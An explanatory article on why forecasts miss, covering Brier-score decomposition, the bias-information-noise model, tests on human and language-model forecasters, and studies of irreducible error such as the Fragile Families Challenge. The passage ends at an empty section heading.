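# Forecasting problems where more information does not help

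## How forecasts are scored and the three sources of error

A forecast is a claim about an outcome that the forecaster cannot yet observe. Gathering more information, the usual advice for improving forecasts, helps with some questions but not others. A forecast can miss because the forecaster lacked evidence, because the forecaster misread the evidence or misunderstood how the outcome comes about, or because nothing knowable at the time settled the matter.

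Two questions from the summer of 2026 show the contrast. One was whether the Bank of Korea would leave its base rate at 2.50% at its July 16 meeting. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight language models this question as of July 1. Without search tools, the models relied on the bank's long run of holds and gave another hold a 60% to 83% chance. With search limited to material from before July 1, they found a split vote on the bank's rate committee, guidance from the governor and accelerating inflation, and every model lowered its estimate to 30% or less. The bank raised the rate to 2.75%. ABC News, in *South Korea's central bank hikes rate for 1st time since 2023* (2026), reported that the increase was generally expected because the governor had said in May that rates should go up at an "appropriate time".

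The other question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models gave this a probability of between 72% and 99%, with and without search. Search returned an industry consensus well above the threshold. Where the researchers checked the models' reasoning, the models that had also found lower forecasts had treated them as unlikely. The film opened at $43.1 million, below every published forecast, so reading more of those forecasts would not have helped.

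### Scoring a probability

All of these figures are probability forecasts, numbers from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) for how likely an event is. A single forecast can almost never be called right or wrong. A forecaster who gave an 83% chance to a hold that never came may still have judged the probability correctly, since events with a 17% chance happen about one time in six. Judging a forecaster therefore requires many forecasts on resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcome is on record. It also requires specifying the information set, which is everything the forecaster could draw on when making the forecast. Wang and colleagues define it as whatever was public before the forecast date.

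Most forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often something happens in a group of comparable cases, called the reference class. The Bank of Korea's run of holds was a base rate, but it was a poor guide once the committee had begun to split. Choosing the reference class is often harder than counting the cases in it. *Disney's live-action 'Moana' crashes to shore with an underwhelming splash* (Bahr, 2026) lists Disney remakes that earned over $1 billion, and also *Snow White*, which opened to $42.2 million. A forecaster who compared *Moana* with the hits would have started from a very different estimate than one who compared it with *Snow White*.

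The standard score for probability forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to give weather forecasters no reason to hedge or game the system. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Because the hold did not happen, the 83% forecast scored 0.69, the square of 0.83, while a forecast of 30% or less scored at most 0.09. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for a forecaster with no skill.

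(The 1950 version adds up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern figure on yes-or-no questions. Older scores need halving before anyone compares them with newer ones.)

The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating exactly what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. If the true chance were 70%, a forecast of 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 only 0.30, so a forecaster would do better by feigning certainty.

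A second test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. For a calibrated forecaster, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In *The Brier score and its decomposition*, Kolassa works through 64 forecasts that take only five values. Nine of the 20 events forecast at 50% happened, which is close to the stated probability. However, two of the eight events forecast at 0% also happened, when none should have.

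A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely cases from unlikely ones. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which half of all cases have a 90% chance, the other half have a 10% chance, and the forecaster says 50% for every case. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.25, whereas someone who can tell the two groups apart scores 0.09 (lower is better).

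The same scoring applies to every forecaster, and three kinds are common. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a one-dollar contract trading at 63 cents implies a chance of about 63%. The price pools what the traders have learned, and researchers often use it as the human forecast to beat. A superforecaster is a person of any rank or expertise with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, where many people answer the same questions and are scored on their answers. An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search and other tools, that gives probabilities for future events. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, takes a yes-or-no question, gathers evidence and returns a probability.

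### Splitting the expected score

A Brier score is a single number, but a bad score can have more than one cause, and a few lines of algebra can separate them.

Let p be the chance of the event given the information set, and let q be the probability that the forecaster states. With chance p the event happens and the forecaster pays (1 − q)². With chance 1 − p it does not, and the forecaster pays q². The expected score is therefore

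p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p.

Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster's answer q appears only in the second term, which measures judgment or model error. That term is zero when q equals p and grows with the square of the distance between them, whether q is too high or too low. The first term, p(1 − p), is the lowest expected score possible with that information, even for someone who uses it perfectly. As Tasche (2021) points out in *Calibrating sufficiently*, the probability given the information is the best estimate that the information allows.

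Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that a central bank will raise its rate. The lowest possible expected score is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 90% adds 0.04, the square of the 0.2 gap, for an expected score of 0.25. Someone who says 50% to everything also scores 0.25, so the overconfidence cancels the whole benefit of having the evidence.

The forecaster can lower the expected score by 0.04 by correcting 90% to 70% on the same evidence. New evidence can also lower it. Suppose the bank publishes the minutes of its last meeting, and such minutes raise the chance to 90% half the time and lower it to 50% the other half. (The two must average 70%, or 70% was not the right forecast beforehand.) The floor is 0.09 when the chance is 90% and 0.25 when it is 50%, which averages 0.17. A forecaster who uses the minutes perfectly therefore also gains 0.04, compared with the old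 floor of 0.21.

| Evidence in hand | Forecast | Floor | Judgment or model error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Original | 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Original plus minutes | 90% whatever the minutes contain | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Original plus minutes | 90% or 50%, as the minutes warrant | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

A forecaster who obtains the minutes but still says 90% gets the same score as before. The floor drops by 0.04, and the error rises by 0.04 because the forecaster is ignoring the new evidence.

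You can't tell from a single question which forecaster is better. If the true chance is 70%, the overconfident forecaster beats the accurate one seven times in ten, scoring 0.01 against 0.09, and loses the other three, scoring 0.81 against 0.49. The accurate forecaster's average advantage is 0.04, which is small compared with the variation between questions. It would take about 84 such independent questions for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error, roughly the point at which statisticians start to treat a difference as real.

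Nobody can observe p on real questions, so analysts group forecasts by stated probability and compare that probability with how often each group's events happened. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recounts how the meteorologist Allan Murphy used such groups in 1973 to split the Brier score into three parts. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency. Resolution is the credit for sorting events into groups whose frequencies differ from the overall one. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for poor calibration. The Brier score is uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. For Kolassa's 64 forecasts, 30 of which came true, uncertainty is 0.249, resolution is 0.061 and reliability is 0.012, which gives a Brier score of 0.199, allowing for rounding.

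That forecaster's judgment error may be larger than 0.012. The person who said 50% to every case had a reliability penalty of zero and still lost 0.16. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give this loss its own term, the gap between what the evidence supports and what remains after the forecaster reduces it to a number. A calibration table cannot detect this loss, so someone has to go back to the evidence and check whether it separated cases that the forecaster gave the same probability.

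### Three sources of error

The error from missing information is the difference between the floor for the evidence in hand and the lower floor for evidence the forecaster could still get. In the worked example, the minutes lowered the floor by 0.04. A forecast is information-limited when such evidence would noticeably improve it, as search did for the Bank of Korea question.

Judgment or model error is the (q − p)² term. It arises when a forecaster misreads the evidence, or reads it correctly but has a wrong model of how the outcome comes about. A forecast with this error is judgment- or model-limited. Part of the error is bias, which leans the same way across many forecasts, and part is noise, which is scatter unrelated to the outcome. One statistical model estimates bias, noise and missing information together.

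Irreducible error is the floor, the error that remains when a forecaster uses a given information set perfectly. The name is a little misleading, because the floor depends on the information set and can drop when the set grows. In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who knew only that frequency could do no better than 0.21 (in modern units), by saying 30% each time. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095 on the same occasions because whoever made them had more information.

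A question can have a high floor even after its outcome is settled. For example, Wang and colleagues asked, as of July 1, 2026, whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The quarter was over, but the statistics office would not publish the estimate until August 13. For anyone relying on public sources, the answer was as uncertain as it would have been in the last few days of the quarter.

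The kind of evidence matters as much as the amount. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which all the records come from a place where outcomes are fair coin flips. The forecaster must predict the outcome in a second place, where a hidden switch determines it, and the records contain no information about the switch. A million more records would leave the forecast at 50%, but one observation from the second place would settle the question. Young concludes that one cannot call an uncertainty reducible or irreducible without specifying which further data are available.

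Floors also differ between targets. In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the same forecasting models on the hourly returns and the trading volumes of the same 1,000 US shares. The return forecasts were almost flat and close to zero, but this flattening largely disappeared for volume. Part of their explanation is that past data predict so little of an hourly return that a calibrated forecast has to stay near the average. A flat forecast of returns can therefore be close to the best available.

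The *Moana* miss is hard to assign to one source of error. On July 1 a forecaster could have known that *Snow White* had opened low the year before and that *Toy Story 5* was already in cinemas competing for the same families. A forecaster who gave those facts proper weight might have said 50% instead of 90%, which would make the miss an error of judgment. But reasons for a flop are easy to find afterward, and perhaps 80% was a fair forecast and the unlikely outcome happened. One outcome cannot show which explanation is right, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can know where the error floor lies.

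### The order of work

Each remedy addresses only one source of error, so the forecaster first needs to identify the source. If evidence within reach would change the probability, that suggests the forecaster is missing information, while a problem with judgment is more likely if another competent person would give a different probability from the same evidence.

The ordinary methods work poorly on three kinds of problem. An event without precedent has no obvious reference class. A reflexive forecast changes the outcome because people act on it, so publishing the forecast shifts p, the probability the forecaster is trying to estimate. A tail risk, the chance of a rare outcome with very large consequences, leaves too few cases for a firm base rate or a meaningful score.

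It makes sense to choose a remedy only after identifying the source of error. More research suits a forecast limited by missing information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado explain that recalibration, which only adjusts the stated numbers, can reduce only the reliability penalty. They add that a forecaster who has lumped different cases together needs a different forecast, built from more of the evidence. If the forecaster is already close to the error floor and no better evidence is available, it is sensible to stop researching and prepare for both outcomes.

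The last step is to decide how far to trust the forecaster, whether a person, a market or an AI system. That depends on the forecaster's record on resolved questions and on whether those questions resemble the current one. For example, a record of 84 interest rate forecasts helps a good deal in judging the next one, but very little in judging a forecast about a film.

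## Testing whether bias, noise or missing information causes the error

Nobody can observe p, the chance that the evidence supports, so a forecaster has to test for the source of error. Asking the same question again can reveal noise, comparing forecasts with outcomes across many questions can reveal bias, and adding or withholding evidence can reveal missing information. It makes sense to test for noise first, because that test requires no outcomes and because noise can be mistaken for an effect of evidence in a later test.

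### Asking the same question again

The repeat test measures how much one forecaster's answers to the same question vary over several attempts. This is easy with a language model, since each run starts afresh. People remember their earlier answers, so an organization can instead give the same file to several colleagues who work separately. Psychologists call this a noise audit.

Suppose a forecaster's answers to a question vary around their mean with variance v. Whatever the outcome, a single answer scores v worse on average than that mean would. The average of k independent answers scores only v/k worse, so averaging ten answers removes nine-tenths of the penalty.

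In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) averaged ten runs per question from a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. This cut its Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to about 0.142. By the formula above, this gain implies that a single run typically landed about ten percentage points from the forecaster's mean answer. *AIA Forecaster* lists some reasons why runs differ, including that a run may miss a key fact, use the wrong base rate, or occasionally just produce an odd result.

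When the scatter is large, the remedy is to average the forecasts. More elaborate ways of combining them can do worse. The AIA team asked a language model to read all the forecasts and produce a single one, but the result was less accurate than the plain mean because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The team had more success with a supervising model that looked for disagreements and ran new searches to resolve them.

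The repeat test can mislead in two ways. Variation between runs is not always noise, since two runs may disagree because they found different articles, and averaging their forecasts loses some of that information. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, a small model trained to reconcile forecasts on related questions improved the score by 9.3% when given the reasoning behind them, but by only 2.7% without it. Consistent answers also do not rule out noise, because a forecaster who relies on the same irrelevant article every time will repeat the same mistake.

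Asking logically related questions catches some errors that repeating the same question misses. A candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote cannot be lower than the chance of winning by at least 5%, yet AI forecasters often break this rule when they answer the two questions separately. Both checks work before any question has resolved. Outcomes are needed only to tell whether the variation in forecasts was noise or reflected information.

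### Looking for a lean

The test for bias compares the average forecast with how often the events happened. It requires "yes" to mean the same kind of outcome in every question. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, their analysis of forecasting tournaments, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) recoded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Without this step, a forecaster who always expects too much change could look unbiased, because their forecasts would be too high on questions about whether things will change and too low on questions about whether things will stay the same.

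On 100 questions, chance alone can easily move the gap between forecasts and outcomes by five percentage points, so the smallest bias they can reliably show is about ten points. Detecting a bias of five points takes about 400 questions. These must be separate questions, because many forecasts of the same question do not amount to many tests. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports about 93,000 predictions from four language models, but they cover only 111 prediction markets, all about the war in Ukraine. The paper counts each market as one case, which leaves 65 independent cases for its questions about territory.

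Bias often means that the forecaster never settled on a base rate. In *OptimismBench* (2026), 14 of 16 language models were biased toward optimistic forecasts and two toward pessimistic ones. When the scenario stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the bias vanished. Copying a number from the question is much easier than finding the right reference class, but the result still suggests looking up a base rate before trying to correct the final number.

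The other remedy is recalibration. The AIA team found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% for an event whose true chance is 85%. They corrected this with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to adjust new forecasts, in this case by moving them away from 50%. They considered this step essential, but when Yuan and colleagues, some of them from the same laboratory, applied it to their GPT-5.1 forecaster, its Brier score got 1.7% worse. A curve fitted to one forecaster on one set of questions may not suit a different forecaster or different questions.

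Hedging is also an error that a lean test can miss. Suppose half the events have an 85% chance and half have a 15% chance, and the forecaster gives them 60% and 40% respectively. The average forecast is 50%, which matches the frequency of the events, so the lean is zero even though every forecast is off by 25 points. A calibration table would reveal the problem.

The opposite mistake is to overemphasize a bias that is real but small. Khandoga and colleagues found a clear bias toward Russian territorial gains, but the squared bias made up only 2% to 9% of the models' total error, so removing it entirely would have left most of the error.

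### Adding or withholding evidence

To test for missing information, the forecaster answers the same questions with and without some piece of evidence, and the researcher compares the scores. The AIA team did this for news search and for the market price, on the 76 questions in their benchmark that came from prediction markets. These are the Brier scores:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
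| Without the market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| With the market price | 0.103 | 0.075 |

Search improved the score by about 0.03 whether or not the model had the market price, so missing information limited these forecasts and the remedy was more research. The table also shows a sign of poor judgment. The model that had the price but no search scored 0.103, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by repeating the price.

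Adding different kinds of evidence in steps shows which one matters. Khandoga and colleagues began with the market's description and current price. In separate conditions, they added a price chart, English-language news, or everything available in English. Finally, they added Ukrainian military sources to the English material. The English material increased the tilt toward Russian gains, and the Ukrainian sources reduced it.

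This test needs more questions than people tend to expect. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that if two sets of forecasts on 100 questions differ by about 0.1, their scores must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. But evidence that moves forecasts by 0.1, if used perfectly, improves the Brier score by only 0.01, the square of the movement, and detecting that takes about 400 questions. Evidence that moves forecasts by 0.2 improves the score by 0.04, as the central bank's minutes did in the earlier example, and about 100 questions are enough to detect that.

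Both versions of the forecast should also be tested on the same questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) describes a simulated tournament of 100 questions with true chances spread evenly from 5% to 95%. A player who always states the true chance has an average score of 0.1675 per question, but luck typically moves that average by about 0.018 in either direction in a single tournament. That is larger than many of the effects researchers look for, and using the same questions cancels much of this luck.

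A poor source of evidence can make it look as though information does not matter. On the larger benchmark, the AIA team's weakest search method scored 0.122 against 0.123 for no search at all, while the best scored 0.114. Someone who tried only the weakest method would have concluded that missing information was not limiting the forecasts. Evidence can even harm a forecast, as the English news did in the Ukraine experiment, so evidence that leaves the score unchanged may still contain material that a better forecaster could use.

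Leaks cause the opposite error. When researchers replay old questions, a search tool can return an article updated after the outcome was known. The AIA team estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information in this way. Mistakes in the recorded outcomes affect every test that uses them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the prediction market Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions incorrectly or in disputed ways.

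### A model that estimates all three together

Testing for each source of error separately is a problem because the sources interact. For example, a noisy forecaster can have good evidence and still score badly. Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates bias, information and noise together from a record of forecasts and outcomes.

In one example, a researcher tosses two fair coins, and a forecaster gives the probability that both land heads. The base rate is 0.25. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. These forecasts have a variance of 0.0625, which equals their covariance with the outcome, so all of their variation carries information.

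Another forecaster sees two tosses but doesn't know that one of them has nothing to do with the game. This person forecasts 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The average forecast is still 0.25, so there is no bias. The variance is now 0.1875, but the covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625. Information is therefore still 0.0625, and the remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise.

The cost of the noise shows up directly in the Brier score. For any set of forecasts, the expected score works out as

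outcome variance − information + noise + bias²,

where bias is the average forecast minus the base rate. The outcome variance here is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The forecaster who saw the real toss scores 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125. The one with the extra, irrelevant toss scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1875 for someone who saw nothing and said 25% every time. Yet if that forecaster looked at the same two tosses again, the answer would be the same, and a repeat test would find no scatter.

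Bias and noise are hard to separate in probability forecasts because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. A strong upward bias, for example, pushes a forecaster's probabilities near 1, where they have little room to vary. The full model avoids this problem by working on an unbounded scale, in three steps.

1. A hidden variable, Z*, decides the outcome. It stands for the sum of all the signals, past and future, that bear on the event, and the event happens if the sum is above zero. Z* follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean μ* sets the base rate. A mean of −0.88, for example, gives a base rate of 19%.
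2. The forecaster forms a reading of the signals, Z, which also follows a normal distribution. Bias, μ, is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*. Information, γ, is the covariance of Z and Z*, and runs from 0 (knowing nothing) to 1 (knowing everything). Noise, δ, is the rest of the variance of Z.
3. The forecaster turns the reading into a probability, Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. The 1 − γ is the variance of the signals that the forecaster has not seen.

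The last step assumes that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise. This assumption is necessary because a forecaster who knew that some signals were irrelevant would discount them, and their record would look exactly like that of a noise-free forecaster with less information.

Satopää and colleagues fit the model to two groups at a time and estimate how much of the difference in Brier score comes from each parameter. The answer depends on the order in which they change the parameters. Suppose one group guesses 0 or 1 at random, for an expected score of 0.5, and the other is always right. Giving the guessers perfect information first leaves their score unchanged, because the noise still makes their forecasts random, and removing the noise then lowers the score by 0.5. In the other order, each step lowers it by 0.25. The researchers average over all possible orders, which here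 attributes 0.375 to noise and 0.125 to information.

### What improved the tournament forecasters

The data came from the Good Judgment Project, a team in the forecasting tournaments that the research agency of the US intelligence services (IARPA) sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for membership of the European Union by the end of 2011. The project tried three ways of improving forecasts:

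- Training was a tutorial on reference classes, averaging and common biases.
- Teaming put people into groups that could debate each other's forecasts.
- Tracking picked the top 2% each year, named them superforecasters and let them work together.

The project assigned people to training and teams at random but selected superforecasters for their performance, so the tracking result partly reflects how they already differed from other forecasters. The table gives Brier scores 30 days before resolution. It also gives shares calculated from the contributions that Satopää and colleagues estimate.

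| Comparison | Brier score | Noise | Bias | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, individuals | 0.21 to 0.19 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Training, teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 82% | 7% | 11% |
| Teaming, untrained people | 0.22 to 0.18 | 59% | 26% | 14% |
| Teaming, trained people | 0.19 to 0.14 | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Tracking, against trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 51% | 30% | 19% |

Noise reduction accounts for the largest share in every row, including the row for training, which was meant to correct biases. The researchers suspect the training helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers.

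The model's estimates imply that untrained individuals put the average probability of change at nearly 40%, but change happened about 19% of the time. Always forecasting 19% would have given a Brier score of 0.15, which is better than they did after reading the news. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing noise would cut a typical group's Brier score by roughly half, while removing bias or supplying all missing information would each cut it by about a quarter.

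Superforecasters extracted more information than untrained individuals (0.60 against 0.32 on the model's scale), but the difference in noise was larger (0.28 against 1.02). In lecture slides also titled *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää reports that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who had access to classified material and traded on the same questions in a prediction market. The two groups pooled their forecasts differently, so judgment may not explain the whole gap.

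The shares due to bias, noise and information change as the deadline approaches. Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the 60 days before resolution, and noise remained the main factor for all three methods. Reducing bias mattered more several weeks before the deadline. For teams and superforecasters, information mattered more in the last days, when there was fresh news to find and share.

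About ten days before resolution, superforecasters briefly became more biased than ordinary teams because they set the probabilities of unlikely events too close to zero. The researchers suspect that the superforecasters were competing for first place. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% will score slightly better on most such questions and much worse on a few, which can seem like a gamble worth taking to someone who cares only about winning.

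### Combining forecasts

If noise is the main source of error, averaging several people's forecasts should be the most effective way to reduce it. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, applied the same model to methods of combining forecasts from the tournaments. Averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals improved the Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information, for a net improvement of about 0.05.

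The loss arises partly because averaging probabilities pulls forecasts toward 50%. Averaging on the model's unbounded scale and then converting back to a probability avoids almost all of this pull. For forecasts of 99% and 50%, the ordinary mean is about 75%, while the mean on the unbounded scale converts to about 88%.

Other methods also reduce bias and combine what different people know. A Bayesian aggregator estimates how much of the disagreement between forecasters is noise and how much comes from different evidence. About half of its gain came from reducing noise. Prediction markets were the best at extracting information, although the comparison used only one year of data. Recalibrating the average forecast against past results also reduced bias and added information, but for long-range forecasts it could introduce noise by fitting chance patterns in the old data.

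Simple averaging worked about as well as any other method for superforecasters, which suggests that most of their remaining disagreement was noise. For distant events, where everyone knows about equally little, the researchers suggest giving forecasters a base rate and then averaging their forecasts. Close to the deadline, they suggest having forecasters share their evidence before averaging or, if that is impossible, using a method that can merge their information.

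### Language models trained under different scoring rules

Satopää and Tetlock, another of the model's creators, later worked with researchers from the forecasting company Lightning Rod Labs to apply it to AI forecasters. For their study, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), they trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, on 7,076 resolved questions. They rewarded each copy under a different strictly proper scoring rule, so honest forecasts earned the highest expected reward under all five. They then tested the copies on 965 other questions.

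The untrained model scored 0.186, and the five trained copies scored between 0.165 and 0.173. The copy trained on the Brier score (0.1648) was almost level with the one trained on the logarithmic score (0.1653), which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The two had improved in different ways. As a percentage of the untrained model's score, the contributions were:

| Training rule | Bias | Noise | Information |
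|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

Reduced bias was the largest part of the gain under all five rules, the reverse of what training did for people. Someone who will act on a single run may prefer the less noisy logarithmic copy, while someone who can run the model several times may prefer the Brier-trained copy, since they can average away the noise and keep the extra information. Taking the median of five runs helped the Brier-trained copy more, improving its score to 0.161, against 0.163 for the logarithmic copy.

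These are small differences from one base model and one set of questions. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for these two rules, the copies trained with the logarithmic rule had slightly better Brier scores. The difference in information and noise persisted, so it is the more reliable finding. The other three rules had only one training run each, so their profiles could be more affected by chance.

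### Limits of the model

The model assumes that signals follow a normal distribution and that forecasters within a group are exchangeable, meaning that they share the same expected bias, information and noise. It can therefore compare trained forecasters with untrained ones, but it cannot assess an individual. It also assumes that questions are independent. The tournament's topics ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice, and forecasts on different questions had an average correlation of only 0.12. Macroeconomic questions that all depend on the same recession would fit this assumption much less well.

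Satopää and colleagues simulated data that moderately violated the model's normality and independence assumptions, and the model still recovered the true parameters with reasonable accuracy. In another simulation, the estimates became steadily more precise as the number of questions increased from 10 to 200. Their comparisons on real data used 87 to 191 questions. They concede that some of the estimated noise could be systematic error that the model fails to capture, although the model gave sensible answers in an experiment where they added the noise and bias themselves.

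The model also cannot identify the cause of error from a single event. The researchers give the example of statistician Nate Silver's forecast that Hillary Clinton had a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election.

The information parameter is also easy to misread. A value of 1 means omniscience, so the gap between a forecaster's score and 1 includes signals that did not yet exist when the forecast was made. A group at 0.60 may already be using all the information available to it. Adding evidence and rescoring shows whether a particular source would help. Researchers need a broader measure to estimate how much of the gap anyone could close, such as the best score that many different methods achieve on the same data.

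## Estimating how much error nobody can remove

No forecaster uses the available information perfectly, so researchers have to estimate the error nobody can remove indirectly. They test many methods on the same data, compare the best forecast with a very simple one, or measure how fast small errors grow.

### Letting many methods compete

When 160 teams using different methods forecast about equally badly from the same data, the data are a more likely cause than the teams, whereas one team's bad forecasts may be its own fault.

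Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran a prediction contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, drawn from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. They also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest: the child's grades and grit, and whether the household faced eviction, material hardship, a caregiver's layoff or a caregiver's job training.

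The organizers scored entries by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the entry's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average. An entry that does no better than predicting the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even for grades and material hardship, about 80% of the squared error from predicting the average remained. A benchmark with four variables did slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. Its variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, plus a measure of the outcome or something close to it at age nine.

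For every outcome, the predictions from the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to the truth, so combining entries barely helped. The teams also predicted poorly for the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as children with very high or very low grades.

This is strong evidence that changing the method would not have helped much. It does not establish the floor, because the best entry's error is the floor plus that entry's remaining model error. The floor could be lower if all 160 teams missed the same thing.

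In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to investigate why life outcomes are hard to predict. They split squared error into irreducible error, which here means the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data, and learning error, their term for judgment or model error.

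The researchers deliberately chose many children whose grades were far above or below the prediction of the best entry, which had an R² of 0.19. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction. The interviews pointed to three sources of irreducible error:

- Some events happened after the last survey. Bella's father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles attended an online school from the basement for one term and often played video games there. That was the term the study recorded, and he reported an average of 1.75 against a predicted 3.15. His mother then moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.
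- Some facts were available but nobody asked about them. An elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school while her mother was in trouble, and her grandparents gave her an address in a better school's area. Her average was 3.75 against a predicted 3.04.
- Some questions were too coarse. Hennessey said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, which does not convey that the two physically fought. Her average was 1.25 against a predicted 2.71.

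Better questions might have improved the forecasts for Lola and Hennessey, but for Bella and Charles only forecasting later would have helped. Different details mattered for different children, so the interviews did not yield a short list of extra questions that would have improved the predictions much.

Learning error is also hard to reduce. If an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only the effects of single variables and pairs of variables, a model would still have 500,500 coefficients to estimate, and the contest supplied grades for 2,121 children. Lundberg and colleagues therefore distinguish adding families, which would reduce learning error but not the floor, from adding variables. More variables would lower the floor but could increase learning error, since there would be more to estimate from the same number of families. The interviews cannot show how much of the remaining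 error is learning error and how much is the floor.

With fewer inputs, researchers can estimate the split by finding near-identical cases and checking how much their outcomes differ. In *Forecasting the Ambient Solar Wind With a Physics-Informed Learned Inner Boundary*, Camporeale, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for the solar wind, the stream of charged particles flowing from the Sun. They estimated its speed near Earth from solar observations and found that those inputs left about 57% of the hourly variance undetermined. This undetermined variance accounted for nearly three-quarters of their model's squared error. For about one fast stream in six, the most similar situations in other years had led to slow wind. A linear formula did as well as a neural network, and they concluded that progress requires new kinds of observation.

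### Comparing the best forecast with a simple one

A contest needs many entrants. A simpler check is to compare the best available forecaster with a model that uses only two or three facts. If the forecaster has far more information but is only slightly more accurate, more information of the same kind will probably not help much either.

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared prediction markets with simple models in *Prediction Without Markets*, using thousands of American football and baseball games and 97 films. Their football model estimated the home team's chance of winning as 58%, the share of games that home teams win, plus half the difference between the home team's and the visitor's win rates over their last 16 games. A home team with ten wins facing a visitor with six gets 0.58 + (0.625 − 0.375)/2, or about 70%. The film model predicted revenue from the number of screens and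 the number of web searches in the week before release. A cruder baseline used only the home advantage for sports and the average revenue for films.

The table shows the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared miss.

| Target | Market | Simple model | Crude baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final margin in points | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Baseball, chance of a home win | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
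| Films, logarithm of opening revenue | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.90 |

The markets beat the simple model by 3% in football and 6% for films. Converted from the logarithmic scale, the market's typical error for films was a factor of 1.9 and the model's was a factor of 2.0. Someone who guessed the average for every film was off by a factor of nearly 7, so the first two facts greatly reduced the error and everything else the traders knew reduced it only a little more.

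Football might be a special case because the league uses salary caps to keep teams evenly matched, so Goel and colleagues repeated the comparison on games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The baseline's error rose to 15.1 points, but the Las Vegas market (13.2) and the simple model (13.5) remained close to each other. They also tried to correct the market for bias for or against particular teams, but the error stayed at 13.3, so the market had no obvious bias to remove.

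Small gains could mean that the market's error is near the minimum possible, or that traders and simple models lack the same important information, and the comparison cannot show which. It does show that the information traders already use has steeply diminishing returns. Goel and colleagues add that a few percent more accuracy can make money for a gambler but will seldom change a company's or a government's decision.

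### The 2026 argument about the ceiling

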